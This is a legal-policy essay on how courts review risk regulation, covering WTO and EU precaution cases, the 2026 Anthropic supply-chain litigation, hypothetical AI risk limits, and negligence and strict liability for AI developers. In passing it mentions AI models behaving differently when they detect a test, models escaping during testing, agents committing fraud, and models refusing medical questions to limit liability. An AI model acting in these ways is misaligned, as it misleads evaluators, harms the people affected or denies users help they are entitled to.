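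Australia–Salmon (1998) separated a country's right to choose how much risk to accept from its duty to assess that risk. Australia had banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out 24 fish diseases. The Appellate Body accepted that a country may aim for zero risk, but Australia still had to assess how likely each disease was to enter and spread, what damage it would do, and how far different precautions would reduce the likelihood. Showing that harm was possible was not enough, though the assessment could be in words instead of numbers. Australia's report did not assess these things adequately. Its zero-risk aim was also hard to defend, because a draft from the previous year had recommended letting the salmon in under certain conditions, and Australia allowed imports of bait herring and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a danger.

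In Japan–Apples (2003), Japan required American growers to inspect their orchards three times a year and maintain a 500-metre buffer zone around them, to keep the bacterial disease fire blight out of the country. Scientists had studied the disease extensively and had not found that ripe, healthy apples spread it. Japan invoked Article 5.7, citing the remaining uncertainty. The Appellate Body said the article applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk adequately, which is different from scientific uncertainty. This test is narrower than the one in EU law, under which inconclusive results from many studies may still justify precaution.

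Under the Pfizer judgment, an EU institution can overrule its scientists if it gives scientific reasons of equal quality. At the WTO, those reasons must also amount to a risk assessment, unless there is too little evidence to carry one out. The difference mattered in EC–Biotech (2006), a WTO case about genetically modified crops. The panel found that the EU had unlawfully delayed approvals through an undeclared moratorium between 1999 and 2003. Six member states had also banned particular products that the EU's own scientific committees had assessed favourably. The panel ruled against these bans because there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and the governments had no assessment that supported a ban. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe.

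### The missing appeal court and rules on AI

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can stop a panel's report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and several dozen other WTO members, but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. In 2021 the EU amended its law so that it can retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling this way. The old decisions remain the best guide to what the agreements mean, but a government that defies them now faces less legal pressure and more risk of a trade war.

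The SPS Agreement covers risks such as pests, diseases and food contaminants, so it would not apply to most AI rules. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would more likely apply to mandatory safety requirements on goods that contain AI, such as cars, robots and medical devices. The EU notified its draft AI Act to other WTO members under this agreement in 2021. The agreement bars technical rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. It does not separately require every rule to be based on a risk assessment, so a precautionary rule would be easier to defend than under the SPS Agreement.

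A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services would then apply, but its strictest obligations cover only the sectors that each government has agreed to open. It also has exceptions for protecting human life and essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on goods has a similar exception for health, which the Appellate Body used in EC–Asbestos (2001) to uphold France's ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body held that France did not have to quantify the risk and could choose to halt it entirely. Ten years earlier, an American court had rejected the EPA's asbestos ban because the agency had failed to analyse milder options.

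### How the tests compare with Benzene

| Test | Who must prove what | Are numbers required? | What is too speculative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene decision | OSHA must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists | No exact probability, but substantial evidence of the size of the risk | Assuming that any exposure to a carcinogen is dangerous |
| Pfizer and Bayer | The authority must support its concern scientifically; in a pesticide review, the producer must then prove that the criteria are met | No | Conjecture with no scientific support |
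| Waddenzee | The authority must be certain that the project will not harm the site | No | A doubt with no reasonable scientific basis |
| Kalkar | The operator must take every precaution that science and technology make necessary | No, but the acceptable probability falls as the harm grows | An accident that is practically out of the question |
| WTO's SPS Agreement | The complaining country must first make a case; the defending country must then answer it | No, but an assessment of a pest or disease must address its likelihood | The theoretical uncertainty that always remains |

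None of these tests strictly requires a numerical estimate of risk, so they differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. OSHA's evidence on benzene would probably have met the Bayer standard, because benzene was a proven carcinogen and the Dow study offered some evidence of harm at low exposures. An EU court would have called this a documented risk of uncertain extent.

But the table exaggerates the contrast between Europe and America. Much of that contrast comes from the statutes. Bayer had to prove its product safe because EU pesticide law requires it, and American pesticide law has the same requirement.

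### Is precaution worth its price?

Supporters of precaution argue that permitting a dangerous product is a worse mistake than banning a safe one. A regulator can lift a ban when better evidence arrives, but if it permits a dangerous product, people may already be ill by then, and some damage, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance, is hard to undo. Moving the burden of proof to the manufacturer also gives the work to the party best able to do it. A manufacturer that can keep selling its product while the science is unclear has little reason to pay for studies that might resolve the uncertainty.

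The main objection is that a ban can cause harm too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because action and inaction both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. It seems to give an answer only because people notice the dangers of the new product and overlook those of its replacement. For example, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution as coal plants replaced part of the lost electricity. Under Kalkar, a court must ask whether a reactor accident is practically out of the question, but nobody has to compare that risk with the harm from burning coal instead.

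The virginiamycin ban could have backfired in a similar way, since animals that fall ill without growth promoters need antibiotics as treatment. In Denmark, where farmers stopped using all such promoters by the end of 1999, antibiotic treatment of young pigs increased. But in 2001 total antibiotic use on farms was still about half its 1994 peak, and resistance in farm animals fell. Researchers found it much harder to show a benefit to human patients.

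Sunstein's objection works best against a principle that ignores the costs of acting, and EU law does not ignore them, as BASF's victory over fipronil shows. The Bayer judgments are still lopsided, because the Commission needed solid evidence that the insecticides were dangerous but only a brief summary of the consequences of banning them, even though it admitted that it lacked a full picture of the alternative pesticides. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 EU laws and court decisions and found that the judges followed the Commission's own guidance more consistently than the legislation did, mainly by insisting on plausible evidence of a hazard. Judges could reasonably require similar evidence about the pesticides farmers would use instead.

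## Testing a government decision on frontier AI in court

No government has set a numerical limit on the risk from an AI model, so no court has reviewed such a limit. But governments have made other decisions about frontier AI that a developer could challenge. In 2026 two American courts reviewed the Defense Department's finding that Anthropic was a security risk to the department's supply chain, and they reached opposite results.

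### Decisions that a court could review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. An analysis on the legal site Just Security noted that the order invoked no existing statute, and argued that courts would immediately block a mandatory scheme without one. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it.

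The government had already acted more forcefully on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the measure under the APA, because the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions from APA review. A court can still consider whether an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute.

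California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law limits how likely a disaster may be. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. It penalises a developer that breaks its own plan, so a judge would mostly compare the developer's conduct with that plan. New York's legislature first voted to forbid releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped that ban and is similar to California's.

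The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It can try to rebut the presumption and can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. The Commission can also fine developers and restrict or withdraw a model, and a challenge to one of those measures would be much harder for the courts to decide.

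Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If the final wording is as broad as that description, a victim would not have to prove that the developer should have foreseen what its agent did. A bipartisan group of senators has called for both criminal and civil liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Judges would apply these liability clauses when trying cases after harm has occurred, not when reviewing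 a regulator's decisions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Both statutes required him to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

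Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case in August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read the statute, which concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, as covering covert acts and not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government's evidence was also weak. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

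Lin found no discussion of milder measures in the record, although the Department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. She concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation became final, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

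The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the statute requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether it would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the Department would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a passage in which the court accepted that Hegseth could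 make "a clean break", instead of taking milder measures, to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" means a deliberately deceptive act because it appears in a list with "sabotage", and that otherwise any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Department disliked would count as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

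Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the wording of the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the wording does not explain why Lin wanted evidence that the Department had considered alternatives, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted a plausible reason for not considering them. Neither court asked how likely Claude was to fail, because neither statute requires an estimate. The cases therefore offer little guidance on how a judge would review a limit on danger to the public.

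On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

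### A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose a federal agency forbids the release of any model judged to have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Today the agency would lose in court because no statute authorises such a rule. Export controls cover foreigners' access to a model, not its danger to Americans at home. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has also required Congress to clearly authorise rules of vast economic and political significance, and a veto over frontier models would probably qualify. The agency would need a new law, perhaps one that let it block models posing "an unreasonable risk of mass casualties".

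The agency would then have to show that a risk at its limit is significant. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the limit is equivalent to an average of one death every ten years. If the victims were random Americans, each person's risk would be about 1 in 3.4 billion a year, or 1 in 76 million over the 45 years that OSHA uses. The agency would have to rely on societal risk instead, but its limit looks lenient by that measure. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, it would be 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, ten times stricter than the agency's.

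A challenger or a careful judge would notice two gaps in the rule. It sets the same limit for an event that kills 1,001 people as for one that kills 100 million, but the German court in the Kalkar case held that the acceptable probability must fall as the harm grows. It also applies the limit to each model separately. If twenty models were each just within the limit and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such an event would be about 1 in 500 a year.

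The estimate is the weakest part of the case. To be 95 percent confident from the safety record alone that a model's risk was below the limit, the agency would need about 30,000 years of use without a disaster, so it would have to build the number from smaller guesses. Analysts might, for example, give a 10 percent chance that a capable group attempts a biological attack in a given year, a 5 percent chance that it gets past the model's safeguards, a 10 percent chance that the model's help makes the difference, and a 20 percent chance that the attack then kills more than 1,000 people. These invented figures multiply to 1 in 10,000. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120.

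Under Baltimore Gas, a court might defer to such a prediction if the agency published its assumptions and explained what would follow if they were wrong. But deferring would not establish whether a model's risk exceeded the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the result would depend largely on who had the burden of proof. When plausible estimates fell on both sides of the limit, the party with that burden would often lose. This would be the agency if it had to show that the risk exceeded the limit, or the developer if it had to show that the risk did not, as a pesticide manufacturer must show that its product is safe.

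The agency would also have to consider alternatives to a ban, such as stronger safeguards or a release to selected customers. It would struggle to dismiss the second as impractical, because OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models that way in June 2026. Under pressure from the administration, the company at first limited them to organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). An agency that never discussed this option would be in the same position as NHTSA when it failed to consider requiring airbags.

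Costs would matter too, because deciding what is "unreasonable" ordinarily requires weighing them to some extent. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing one every ten years is worth about $1.3 million a year. Blocking a leading model could cost its developer billions. In the California case, Anthropic presented evidence that the Pentagon's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". An agency blocking a model could justify costs that large only by counting larger disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing ten million people averages 1,000 deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth about $13 billion. But the agency would need some evidence that such a disaster was that likely.

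Finally, the agency would have to explain its decision on each model. To avoid the mistakes Lin's ruling identified, it should finish its analysis before announcing a decision, give the same reasons in court, and act consistently with them. If it blocked one company's model and approved a rival's with similar results, it would have to say why. Even an agency that did all this would probably lose many cases over the estimate, unless Congress had put the burden on developers.

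### Limits based on computing power or tests

A limit on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, avoids most of the argument about measurement, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it used and an agency can check the figure against the developer's records. But the agency would struggle to defend the connection between compute and danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed limit will miss it. The limit would also catch large models that are harmless. A court would probably accept these errors in a rule that only required developers to register a model and test it, since the burden is small, but it would be much less likely to accept them in a ban.

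Capability tests measure something closer to the harm. An agency might forbid the general release of a model without specified safeguards if the model substantially helps untrained people complete a difficult step in making a pathogen. To test this, it could compare a group using the model with a group using only ordinary internet access. If 15 of 50 people succeeded with the model and 5 of 50 without it, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Judges have reviewed evidence like this for decades. They can ask whether the groups were comparable and whether the task resembled the real one, without having to estimate how many terrorists there are.

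The agency would still have to explain why that much help is dangerous, but only once, when it wrote the rule, rather than for every model. Developers could object that success in a laboratory exercise does not mean success in an attack. The public could object that testers may fail to find a model's full abilities, or that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. These objections concern the quality of an experiment, and courts usually defer to an agency on such questions if it has answered the objections.

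A ban based on a capability limit would be easier to defend in court than one based on a compute or probability limit. This adds a legal reason to prefer capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues do. Compute is best suited to deciding which models to test.

### Why a case may never get a full hearing

Deference on national security can weaken every step of review. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the final ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Tuli argues in *Deference Should Follow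 Expertise, Not Pretext* (2026) that courts must separate genuine security judgments from pretextual ones. Lin did so by comparing officials' statements with their actions, which required no military expertise.

Voluntary arrangements are harder to review because a company that agrees to a request has nothing obvious to challenge. OpenAI accepted government access for GPT-5.6, though it said this kind of access should not become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system involuntary licensing in practice. If a developer did sue, Lin's ruling would help it. Hegseth had announced in a post an order barring military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and Lin treated it as a final action because it demanded immediate compliance. A private request backed only by an unspoken threat would be much harder to prove. Members of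 the public who thought the government too lenient would usually lack standing, since each bears so little of the risk.

Secrecy is another problem, because nobody can show that an agency ignored its own criteria if those criteria are unpublished. The statute in Lin's case also limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its determination, although Anthropic had several ways around this limit, according to an article on Lawfare. The limit stopped mattering when the government filed the entire record publicly. In a case about biological weapons or cyberattacks, the government might instead ask the judge to read classified evidence that the developer could not see or answer.

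Models also change faster than courts decide cases. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took 200 days from petition to ruling, while the export-control restrictions on Anthropic's two models lasted 19 days. A court can sometimes rule on a short-lived measure after it has ended, if the same company is likely to face it again, but by then the measure has already harmed the launch. A regulator has a similar problem, since a test that took two years to adopt might be useless for the models then on sale. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of the usual procedures so that it could update its tests quickly, but judges would then have a thinner record to review.

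## Judging whether a company took reasonable care

A frontier AI developer can face a negligence claim even if no regulator has power over its models. After the harm, a jury decides whether the developer was as careful as it should have been. The claimant does not have to show that the developer exceeded an official limit.

### Duty, breach and the reasonable person

The judge first decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. It usually did, because anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger other people's bodies or property owes them reasonable care. There are exceptions: *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Most courts also recognise only narrow duties to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, which matters a good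 deal for chatbots.

The jury then decides whether the defendant breached the duty by failing to do what a reasonable person would have done. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that this standard ignores personal shortcomings. A newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as everyone else, and a hobbyist who builds AI models would have to know the techniques that a reasonably prudent model builder knows. Neither the hobbyist nor a large company would have to adopt new research before the field had established that it works.

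### The Hand formula

On January 4, 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier soon after men from a tug had adjusted their mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man in charge of it had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its owner claimed the losses from the companies responsible for the tug, and they replied that the owner was partly to blame.

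In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this rule, known as the Hand formula, the owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

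Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, but that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The bargee had been away for 21 hours and had made up an excuse. During that time, wartime crews were constantly moving barges in and out. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

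The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the common law many courts follow, published a looser version in 2010. Section 3 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm lists three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. A jury doesn't have to multiply them and may consider other factors. The word "foreseeable" limits the inquiry to what the defendant could have known when it acted.

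### A $50 million safeguard

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion harm from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Expected harm would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million. That reduction is twice the safeguard's cost, so omitting the safeguard is negligent under the formula.

The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the reduction in risk, not with the risk that remains. If a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster remains, a second safeguard that halves it would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. If that safeguard would cost another $150 million a year, the developer could leave it out and still have taken every precaution the formula requires. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on risk. The acceptable level depends on the cost of reducing it further, much as feasibility determined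 how much risk OSHA left in place for welders.

The burden also includes costs to other people. If the first safeguard blocked legitimate answers worth $80 million a year to users, its full cost would be $130 million, and the developer could reasonably omit it.

The probabilities are the hardest to settle. The safeguard is worth $50 million if it lowers the annual chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. The victims' expert might estimate a reduction of 1 in 1,000, and the developer's expert 1 in 10,000. Those estimates are far closer together than the ones for formaldehyde, but they lead to opposite verdicts.

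### What jurors make of it

Jurors seldom hear about the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted, with no mention of costs or probabilities. The formula is more useful to judges deciding whether a case should go to a jury and to lawyers choosing which evidence to present.

A company that shows jurors its own cost-benefit calculation takes a risk. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. His lawyers presented evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the fuel tank in such a crash. In 1978 the jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive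 award to $3.5 million. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court criticised Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits" and upheld the reduced award.

People usually connect the case with a memorandum that Ford wrote for NHTSA about fuel leaks when vehicles of all makes rolled over. The memorandum compared the cost of preventing the leaks, $137 million, with a benefit of $49.5 million from avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, showed that the popular account is wrong. The trial judge kept the memorandum from the jury, and Ford had taken the value of a life from NHTSA itself. The comparison depends heavily on that value. At the $13 million or so that agencies use today, the 180 deaths alone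 would come to about $2.3 billion, well above the cost even after adjusting it for inflation.

Experiments suggest that companies other than Ford would provoke similar anger. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave car-safety cases to nearly 500 people eligible for jury service. These mock jurors tended to impose larger punitive awards on a company that had weighed costs against lives than on one that had not. Placing a higher value on a life did not help the company, and seemed to increase the award by giving jurors a bigger number to start from.

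Hindsight makes things worse for defendants. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those judging in advance, 24 percent thought the city should pay for it. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference. Participants in both experiments worked from written or recorded summaries, without the witnesses and long deliberation of a real trial, so the size of the effects in court is uncertain. It is still plausible that hindsight counts against defendants in court, and AI cases may be especially prone to this. Fathom, a policy advocacy group, sympathises with a juror who must decide whether a company chose the right tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy.

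### Industry custom

Jurors who cannot judge a safeguard for themselves may ask what other companies were doing. The leading case on this kind of evidence, *The T. J. Hooper*, is also about tugs. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather. A gale then sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no radios to receive the forecasts that would have led their crews to take shelter. Most owners of coastal tugs did not supply radios, but Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable.

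Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice. But he said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the ruling as a comparison between the cost of a radio and the cost of the lost cargo. Strictly, the Hand formula would compare the radio's cost with the cargo's value multiplied by how much the radio reduces the chance of losing it. That test would easily justify a cheap radio on a stormy coast, but it might not justify a costly safeguard against a rare AI disaster.

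According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a company's failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Evidence that a company followed them helps its defence, but it may still lose.

Most frontier developers now publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test models for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond if they find any. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, a claimant can argue that it was careless. Courts usually admit a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of negligence but do not treat it as conclusive, since otherwise the most cautious companies would face the strictest standards. A rival's precautions can matter as much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model, and OpenAI has limited some cybersecurity uses to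 customers it has vetted. If another company released an equally capable model with neither precaution, a claimant could cite both as proof that better precautions were available.

Official guidance can have a similar effect even when it is voluntary. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards. Kierans and colleagues argue that such voluntary standards can already have legal force, because a court can use them to decide what reasonable practice is.

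A developer that tested nothing would have ignored the framework's general advice to identify, measure and manage risks. But the framework gives much less guidance on what level of risk is acceptable. Choi points out that it leaves thresholds to "human judgment" and says that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. If a developer's tests found a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, it could claim to have followed the guidance whether it released the model or held it back.

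Kierans and colleagues want NIST to fill some of the gaps with templates for recording how a developer responded to warnings and why it accepted each trade-off. They argue that good records make companies safer and reduce their liability, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation can help a defendant. Viscusi's experiment suggests that records can hurt a defendant when they put a price on lives. A record of which safeguards a developer considered, tested and adopted would probably serve it better than one explaining why a known danger was too expensive to fix.

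### When the product is on trial

A claimant can sometimes rely on a defect in the product instead of proving that the company was careless. A product has a design defect if the whole line is dangerous in a way that a better design would have avoided. Many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either test. Under its risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In the $50 million example, the developer would then have to show that the safeguard was not worth having.

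The risk-benefit test is so close to the Hand formula that Choi considers most of modern product liability law to be negligence in substance. Early supporters of product liability wanted injured people to recover without proving fault, but judges gradually returned to reasonableness because they thought the results were fairer. Choi also worries that judging a product separately from its makers suits goods that are finished when they leave the factory better than it suits AI. AI companies keep altering their models after release, and users adapt them, so a developer might disclaim responsibility for whatever happens later.

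Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan points out that even if they decide it is, product liability law mainly covers products that a business sells or distributes. It might not cover a model that escaped during testing or that a thief copied, although these are among the ways a frontier model could do the most damage.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, a defendant must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Restatement (Third) requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Frontier AI development might qualify, since only a few companies do it and some of its risks are very large. However, van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts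 are reluctant to add new activities to the list, and rarely hold manufacturers, such as gun makers, strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. It will also become harder to argue that frontier development is uncommon as more companies build capable models.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that lawmakers and courts should apply strict liability anyway. In Weil's view, negligence cases concern the precautions a company might have added, so they cannot deal with a model that causes harm in a way nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, because a jury would have no missing safeguard to identify. Economists make the related point that negligence law does not account for how much of a risky activity people undertake. A lorry driver who takes a long scenic route endangers more pedestrians than necessary, but no court would call careful driving negligent because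 the trip was too long. Under strict liability, drivers would have to pay for every injury they caused, so they would take that extra danger into account.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that argued in its defense that it had no way to control its model would risk punitive damages. This argument is convincing if the release was unreasonable from the start. But if the benefits of release did outweigh the danger and the disaster happened anyway, the victims would bear the loss under negligence law, whereas the developer would bear it under strict liability.

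The main objection to making the developer pay is that it would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses may save many patients without earning the developer anything for it, while one plausible but mistaken suggestion leads to a lawsuit. The developer's safest course would be to make the model refuse medical questions. Ramakrishnan compares this with vaccines, where manufacturers probably stopped making some products because of the liability. Weil would solve the problem with public subsidies for beneficial AI. However, a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to refuse, because the developer would collect it whether or not the model answered the risky question. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular users, and it is hard to imagine an agency running such a scheme.

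Choi adds that strict liability produces better precautions only if developers know, or can discover, how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost. If they can't, it mainly makes releasing the model more expensive. For people who think frontier models are too dangerous to release, that is a reason to prefer strict liability.

### Adapting negligence to AI

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but change it in two ways. The first is a malfunction doctrine. If a model encourages a user to kill himself, or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. The claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, but would not need an expert to testify about how the developer trained it. Courts already allow a similar inference in some cases, such as when a barrel falls out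 of a warehouse window. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

The change would help claimants who cannot find an independent expert, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. But barrels rarely fall unless somebody was careless, whereas a very widely used model may occasionally misbehave despite excellent precautions. If a model held a billion conversations a year and went badly wrong in one out of every hundred million, it would produce ten shocking cases a year. One such case is weak evidence that the developer was careless. This is less of a problem under the weaker version of the doctrine, since jurors may hear about the other conversations and decide for the developer.

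The second change would widen the duty of care. Suppose a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that sexually traumatises a child without physically injuring anyone. The victim would often have no claim under ordinary negligence rules. A general duty to avoid financial or emotional harm would go too far, because users could sue when a company retired a chatbot they loved. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. This has some precedent in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a charity sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had committed fraud, although the loss was purely financial. Judges would still have to decide one by one which human wrongs the duty covers, and some, such as fraud, depend on a state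 of mind that a model may not have.

Choi focuses on the people who design, test and maintain the system, and suggests that a professional standard may suit them better than the reasonable person standard. Doctors can defend themselves by showing that they followed an accepted school of practice, even if most of their colleagues reject it. AI developers also disagree about methods, and a jury has no good way to choose between those methods. Under a professional standard, the developers' experts would have to testify about what the industry does, and courts could still hold developers liable for practices that no school accepts. But this standard has the weakness Hand identified in the tug case. There are only a handful of frontier companies, so a standard based on their customs would let them decide how careful they have to be, and competition gives them reasons to keep that standard low.

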